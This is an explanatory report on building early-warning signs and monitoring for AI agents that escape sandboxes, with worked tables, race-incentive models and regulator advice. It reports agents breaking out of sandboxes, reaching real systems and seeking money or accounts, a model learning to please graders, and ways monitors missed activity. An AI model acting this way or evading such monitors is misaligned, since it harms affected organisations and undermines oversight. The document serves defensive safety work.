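Accurate signals can still fail if the people who need to act suspect the sender's motives. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses this problem for two competing AI companies. Each has a private warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. The companies fear falling behind their competitors, so they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action, and even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together.

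Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, both companies take that whole loss into account, and either company's AI could cause it. A safety project costs each company $5 billion. If only one company acts, it also loses $45 billion in market position and removes only half the danger. Acting alone is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 10%, since $50 billion is a tenth of $500 billion. Acting together is worthwhile above 0.5%. If a warning puts the risk at 5%, neither company has enough reason to act alone, although both would benefit from acting together.

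The companies' own statements fit this result. Anthropic does not promise to follow the strictest safety measures unilaterally. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Constantin reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The pause suggests that a company can get out of the trap, though it came after an agent had escaped.

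The second result is that a company can undermine trust in all the evidence it shares if it shares only the most alarming evidence to make a warning seem more severe. Suppose an honest company would announce a danger 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. A rival that initially puts the probability of danger at 1% should raise it to about 15% after an announcement. If the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the company would announce a danger whatever it found, it should raise its estimate to only 1.8%.

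According to the model, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. Outside reviewers could do some of this verification. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over its AI research threshold, for example, should make any future agreement between them more convincing. Disclosures that hurt the sender are also easier to believe. Pachocki acknowledges, for instance, that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors more clearly where it stands.

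These results come from a theoretical model, so they depend on its assumptions. There are more than two leading AI companies, and governments can change the incentives by requiring everyone to disclose or pause.

### What repeated false alarms do

People can stop heeding even an honest sender if its warnings are wrong too often. Some of the best evidence comes from tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue many of them and officials record the casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. A one-standard-deviation increase in that ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

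Later surveys complicate this. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents said they took shelter, and that residents did not know how often their local warnings were wrong. The first study measured casualties, which are harder to misreport than one's own behaviour, but areas with more false alarms could also differ in ways it did not control for.

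Fatigue seems more likely on a safety team than among those residents, because the same few people see every alarm and learn how each one turned out. In the earlier example of a $2 million indicator that catches half of all failures, monitoring was worthwhile if the probability of failure was above about 1 in 1,250 a year. If tired staff acted on only 40% of alarms, real or false, the indicator would in effect catch 20% of failures. The company would also waste less on false alarms, but the break-even probability would still rise to about 1 in 715.

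One remedy is to raise fewer alarms, though this means missing more failures. Another is to automate a first response that causes little disruption, such as suspending a single agent until somebody has looked at its log, so that the response doesn't depend on anyone's patience.

### Would the most dangerous systems give any warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), doubt that clear warnings will come in time. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to stop it. Any disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that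 they needed to build better AI for defence.

They also do not expect the danger to grow visibly in proportion to capability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, and they expect people to dismiss each slightly more serious escape attempt as old news until one succeeds. They doubt that people would respond well even to a clear warning, noting that governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after Covid-19, even though a laboratory accident remained a possible cause. They also argue that AI developers cannot yet trace a model's behaviour to its cause the way NASA's engineers could after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts. The engineers could trace the probable fault to worn insulation near a leaking coolant line.

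The main counterargument is that dangerous abilities may arrive unevenly, so a model could be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether it will be caught. Companies also replace models often, so a model with hidden aims might act early because it expects its developer to retrain it. Either could lead to a failed attempt that people notice. The incidents of 2026 partly support this, since OpenAI had two months of signs before the break-in at Hugging Face.

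The response was also more than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares saw in August 2025. OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic some of its releases, though OpenAI did so only after the break-in. The incidents don't show what a far more capable system would do, since people can only count the attempts they noticed. Systems somewhat stronger than today's seem likely to give gradual signs, but the objection is hard to answer for a system that is much better at hiding than its monitors are at detecting.

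Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that some failures would give no sign. If half of all failures were like this, the sensitivity of the $2 million indicator would fall from 50% to 25%, and watching it would beat doing nothing only if the probability of failure were above about 1 in 625 a year. But if the company could take the same $10 million precaution without waiting for an alarm, doing so would beat doing nothing above about 1 in 1,000, and waiting for the alarm would not be the best choice at any probability. For precautions this cheap, Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to act now follows from the arithmetic.

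If the alternative to monitoring were an expensive precaution, however, such as suspending every model for the year at a cost of $5 billion, monitoring would remain the better choice up to a probability of roughly two in three, even with a sensitivity of 25%. It would also still catch weaker systems and human misuse, which can do enormous harm without superintelligence.

If the objection is right, signs of a model misbehaving would come too late or not at all. A team that took it seriously would give more of its list to signs that appear before such a system exists, such as a sudden acceleration in perplexity or in the pace of AI research. It would set its tripwires well below the level it feared. It would treat a year without alarms as very weak evidence of safety, because the team would see the same thing if a dangerous system gave no sign.

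## How could a company or regulator draw up its own list?

Suppose the safety team reserves three of the ten places on its list for warning signs of one failure, in which an AI agent acts outside the environment it has permission to use. The team doesn't know how often this will happen or how much harm it will do, but it can still choose the three signs by a procedure that other people can follow and criticise.

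A company or regulator should start by defining the failure precisely enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it happened. For example, the definition could be "an agent enters or changes a system that nobody authorised it to use". Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues make the same point about disease in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*. An unusual rise in cases is a reason to investigate, but a health department can't measure how well it detects outbreaks until it has decided what an outbreak is.

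### Finding the assumptions

The research institute RAND developed a useful method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planners could no longer rely on extrapolating from current trends. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the current plan, and keep those that would force a significant change of plan if they were false.
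2. Find the ones that could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure anyway.

If people plan a picnic on the assumption that the weather will be dry, clearing a space indoors is a hedging action. There is no shaping action, because nobody can stop the rain.

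The safety team plans to test dangerous skills inside a sandbox. This plan assumes that the sandbox is closed, that the agent can complete its task inside it, that the agent will stay within its limits, and that somebody will see an alarm in time. Dewar and colleagues expect unstated assumptions to be the hardest to find and the most valuable. In one example, from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that the internet connection in their tests was open.

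People outside the team can help with the second step. RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and to choose ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible. The safety team could similarly ask colleagues to imagine returning from leave to learn that an agent has escaped, and to choose the ten questions they would want answered.

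Dewar and colleagues prefer signposts that are unambiguous and hard to fake, and they expect most assumptions to need several. They admit that the method can't replace judgement and that nobody can prove in the short term that it works. They judge it mainly by whether planners find it useful, which is weak evidence that it picks the right signs.

### Writing the paths and a harmless rival

The team next turns the assumptions into ways the failure could happen:

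- **Open connection:** someone leaves internet access on by mistake, and an agent that can't reach its practice target attacks a real one.
- **Break-out:** an agent exploits a flaw in the sandbox.
- **Misused access:** an agent with permission to use the internet does things there that nobody approved.
- **Ordinary work:** an office agent finds a payment password and rents an outside server so that it can keep running after its task ends.

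The first three happened in 2026. The fourth is invented. The team should include at least one invented path so that it doesn't prepare only for incidents that have already happened.

It also needs a harmless explanation for the same evidence. In this case, the agent may be doing only what a hacking exercise allows, such as scanning machines, stealing passwords and exploiting flaws on a practice network.

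For each path, the team works backwards from the harm. Before an agent can break into a real company, it has to find an open route and connect to an outside address. It may have started looking for a route because its task was impossible. The team can therefore monitor for tasks with no known solution, failed isolation checks and network records of outside connections. It then asks how often a permitted exercise would leave the same traces. Stolen passwords are a poor sign because they appear in permitted exercises as well as real break-ins. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. That is a much better sign because a practice network should not require it.

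### Rating the candidates

Five or more people with different jobs should independently rate every candidate sign before discussing them. Each person should also write down what they would do if the sign appeared tomorrow. If nobody can name an action, the team drops the sign. For example, the team would drop a model's score on a hacking test if every current model already goes into the same sandbox whatever it scores. The raters then discuss the signs they disagree about most, rate those again and use the median rating.

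The table gives illustrative ratings for the eight remaining signs. A 5 is always good, so a 5 for cost means the sign is cheap to monitor.

| Sign (illustrative ratings) | Sensitivity | Diagnosticity | Lead time | Observability | Hard to manipulate | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check before the run reaches the internet | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 23 |
| The task has no known permitted solution | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
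| The agent makes an unapproved outside connection | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| The agent attacks the sandbox's own software | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 21 |
| The agent tries to open an outside account or get money | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| The agent's reasoning says a target may be real | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| The agent tries to abandon its task | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| An outside organisation complains | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 21 |

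The team sets a minimum of 2 for lead time, which rules out complaints. The team should still read complaints, but they arrive too late to take one of the three places on the list. The choice among the remaining candidates depends on the weights.

| Weights (illustrative) | Three highest totals |
|---|---|
| All equal | Check before the run (23), unapproved connection (22), attack on the sandbox (21) |
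| Sensitivity counts three times | Unapproved connection (30), no known solution (28), check before the run (27) |
| Diagnosticity counts three times | Outside account or money (30), attack on the sandbox (29), unapproved connection (28) |

A team that fears missing a failure would favour the second set, and a team with few people to investigate alarms would favour the third. The unapproved connection appears in all three sets, so a team can choose it without agreeing on the weights.

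The totals do not show whether the three signs cover different paths. With equal weights, none of them would reliably reveal an agent misusing internet access that it had permission to use. The check before the run also doesn't need a place on the list, because the team can easily close the connection if the check fails. As Karnofsky argued for tripwires, advance commitments are most useful for precautions that are burdensome or slow. The team makes the check a condition of starting any run and gives its place on the list to outside accounts and money. It uses the lack of a known solution to decide which runs to watch most closely.

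### Deciding who does what

Each chosen sign needs an owner, a threshold and an action. The arrangements below are also illustrative.

| Sign | Owner | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved outside connection | Security engineer on call | One | Block it, suspend the run and read the log within 30 minutes |
| Attack on the sandbox's software | Head of the testing platform | One confirmed, or three suspected in a day | Stop every run on the platform until engineers have repaired it |
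| Outside account or money | Safety researcher on duty | One attempt | End the run, warn anyone affected and search earlier runs of the same task |

The owner must be able to take the action without anyone's approval. Part of it can be automated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for agents probing their boundaries or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The monitor blocks the agent's action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

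Some actions shouldn't wait for a warning sign. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well anyone could foresee the failure, and how long the action would take to work. An action can wait if the warning will come early enough. If the warning will come too late, the organisation should consider acting now. If there will be no warning, the action can wait only if it would still help after the failure. Suspending a run takes seconds, so it can wait for an alarm. Rebuilding a weak sandbox might take six weeks, but an unapproved connection might give only a few minutes' notice, so the team should start rebuilding now.

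### Leaving room for surprises

The team should reserve some staff time, perhaps a tenth, for investigating behaviour that fits nothing on the list. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed a sign that few teams would have listed in advance. A model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders, and discarded three days of training.

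Someone also has to check the alarms that people dismiss. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes rejected correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer. A second person could review a random sample of dismissed alarms each month.

The list needs a review date, such as three months ahead, but some events should trigger an earlier review. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about an AI system may no longer hold after a change to its model, instructions, tools or way of working. The team should therefore test its warning signs again when the system gets a new model, even if the last review was a week ago.

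### Replaying past incidents and quiet periods

Before adopting the list, the team should run it on old logs. Anthropic tested several existing monitors this way after its incidents. The monitor in its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. Another monitor, which reads logs afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor classified the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the log, the monitor flagged about 50%.

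A third group of monitors, built to stop hacking, flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three incidents. But Anthropic does not use them in hacking tests because they flag too much, including permitted work. A replay that contains only incidents would miss this problem and make such monitors look excellent.

The team should therefore mix the incident logs with, say, 1,000 randomly chosen runs of the same kind that have no known incident. Whoever judges the alarms shouldn't know which runs had incidents. If a sign never appears in the 1,000 random runs, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%. That could still mean up to about 420 false alarms in a set as large as the 141,000 runs Anthropic first searched. Someone should also read a sample of the random runs closely, because they may contain unnoticed incidents. Anthropic's first search missed one.

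The replay provides much less evidence about sensitivity. A sign that appears in all four of Anthropic's incidents could still have a true sensitivity as low as 47%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The team should also set some incidents aside for testing while it chooses its signs, since a list written to fit an incident will detect it. METR's catalogue has 44 cases but no matching set of runs without incidents, so the team can use it to find misses but not to estimate false-alarm rates.

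### Looking for a silent path

Past incidents can't show whether the list covers a new kind of failure, so the team should ask people who did not write the list to describe a path to serious harm that triggers none of the three signs, and then to try that path in a safe copy of the system.

They might quickly find a gap. Suppose an agent is allowed to use a public code site through the company's account. It could add malicious code to somebody else's project without making an unapproved connection, attacking the sandbox or opening an account. The team could close this gap by widening its first sign from unapproved connections to any change the agent makes to an outside system that its task does not list. It would then have to replay the quiet runs to check whether the wider sign raises more false alarms.

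The second team should also plant some harmless violations without telling the staff on duty. As Buehler and colleagues note about terrorism, the main purpose of watching for a very rare event may be reassurance. But a lack of alerts is reassuring only if tests have shown that the system can detect events of that kind and size.

### Checking the list in use

*Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, by German, Lee and colleagues and published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes a method that suits this kind of list. Evaluators involve the people who use the information, describe the system and its purpose, agree on standards, gather evidence, and recommend whether to keep, change or stop the system. The evidence covers nine qualities, which a safety team could measure as follows.

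| Quality | Possible measure for the safety team |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Number of people an alarm passes through before someone can act |
| Flexibility | Days needed to add a new sign |
| Data quality | Share of log entries that are incomplete |
| Acceptability | Share of engineers who report odd behaviour when they see it |
| Sensitivity | Share of known violations that raised an alarm |
| Predictive value | Share of investigated alarms that were real |
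| Representativeness | Share of each kind of run that the logs cover |
| Timeliness | Time from violation to alarm, and from alarm to action |
| Stability | Share of the time that monitoring works |

Anthropic's monitoring was weak on representativeness because it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation runs after the fact. The largest gap in its coverage was in tests run by outside partners. To assess timeliness, Buehler and colleagues recommend timing each stage separately. The UK AI Security Institute's alarm came three days after the first unsanctioned behaviour, so a better warning sign could have saved days, while a faster staff response could have saved an hour at most.

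German and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity with capture-recapture, a technique that compares two separate searches. Suppose the automatic monitor finds 20 real violations in three months, a separate manual search finds 15, and 12 are in both. The monitor caught 12 of the manual search's 15, so its sensitivity is about 80%. Its 20 violations are then about 80% of the true total, which is about 25. If both searches tend to miss the same violations, the true total is higher than 25 and the monitor's sensitivity is below 80%.

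German and colleagues judge a monitoring system's usefulness by what people did with its information. In 1983 Kentucky spent $4,299 on seeking out reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them. This found nine extra cases and, through treatment of those patients' contacts, prevented an estimated seven more, at about $614 per case prevented. A safety team could count the runs it stopped and the flaws it repaired because of each sign. A sign that has led to no action after a year is a candidate for removal, but German and colleagues warn that restarting a system can cost much more than keeping it going. A year without action is also weak evidence that a sign of a rare disaster is useless.

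### What the regulator should watch

A regulator should draw up its own list, because it can't see everything the company can. Without access to the company's logs, it might rate the observability of unapproved connections at 1 instead of 5, which would cut that sign's total from 22 to 18. Complaints from outside organisations would still total 21. They also give a regulator more lead time, since a complaint about one company can be an early warning for the others.

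The regulator would miss too much if it relied on complaints alone. In July, the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. So the regulator needs a short list of events that companies must always report, like WHO's list of smallpox and a few other diseases. The list could include any unauthorised entry by an agent into an outside system, even if it does no harm.

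In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed other sources for the US government, including regular interviews with AI company staff, a hotline answered by people trained in AI risks, and inspectors based inside the companies. In one of their scenarios, employees are worried about a new system but don't know whom to tell.

A regulator's main advantage is that it can compare companies. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet through tests that the same supplier had misconfigured. Each company could see only its own case, but a regulator with both reports could have warned all of that supplier's customers. To compare companies fairly, the regulator needs to know how much each one uses its agents. For example, a company with twelve violations in 400,000 hours of agent work has a lower rate (3 per 100,000 hours) than a company with five violations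 in 50,000 hours (10 per 100,000). Pan and colleagues point out that accounts of AI incidents usually leave out this kind of figure.

A company also has an interest in deciding that its own alarms were false, so somebody else should check a sample of those decisions. Government bodies can have the same conflict of interest. The UK AI Security Institute's incident, for example, happened in its own test. An independent investigator may help in both cases. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to study the company's incidents, with access to logs from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information.

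A company can suspend an agent in seconds, which no regulator can do. A regulator with the right legal powers can order several companies to pause at once, so that none falls behind its competitors by pausing alone. It makes sense for the company to monitor individual runs, and for the regulator to monitor how well the company does this and look for patterns across the industry. The regulator should also agree in advance what would trigger its emergency plans, and practise those plans with the companies.

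### When a number becomes necessary

A company can use this procedure without estimating the probability of disaster as long as the actions are cheap. Suppose instead that an alarm would make the company pause all training, and that a false alarm would cost $2 billion. Monitoring costs $2 million a year, the chance of a false alarm in a harmless year is 5%, and the sign catches half of all failures, avoiding a loss of $10 billion each time. Monitoring then breaks even if the probability of failure is 1 in 50 a year. Two experts who put the risk at 1 in 20 and 1 in 500 could agree to watch the $2 million indicator in the earlier example, but they would disagree about this one. The company would need a better estimate of the risk or a cheaper first response.

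A regulator also needs numbers if it wants to say that the remaining risk is low enough to allow a release, because a good list can show that monitoring works without showing how much risk is left.

The team can start collecting data for such an estimate by recording every violation and the hours its agents work. This would soon give a usable rate for minor violations. To estimate the rate of disasters from that, the team would also have to estimate how often the remaining safeguards fail together. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the team can't just multiply the failure rates of monitors that share a model.
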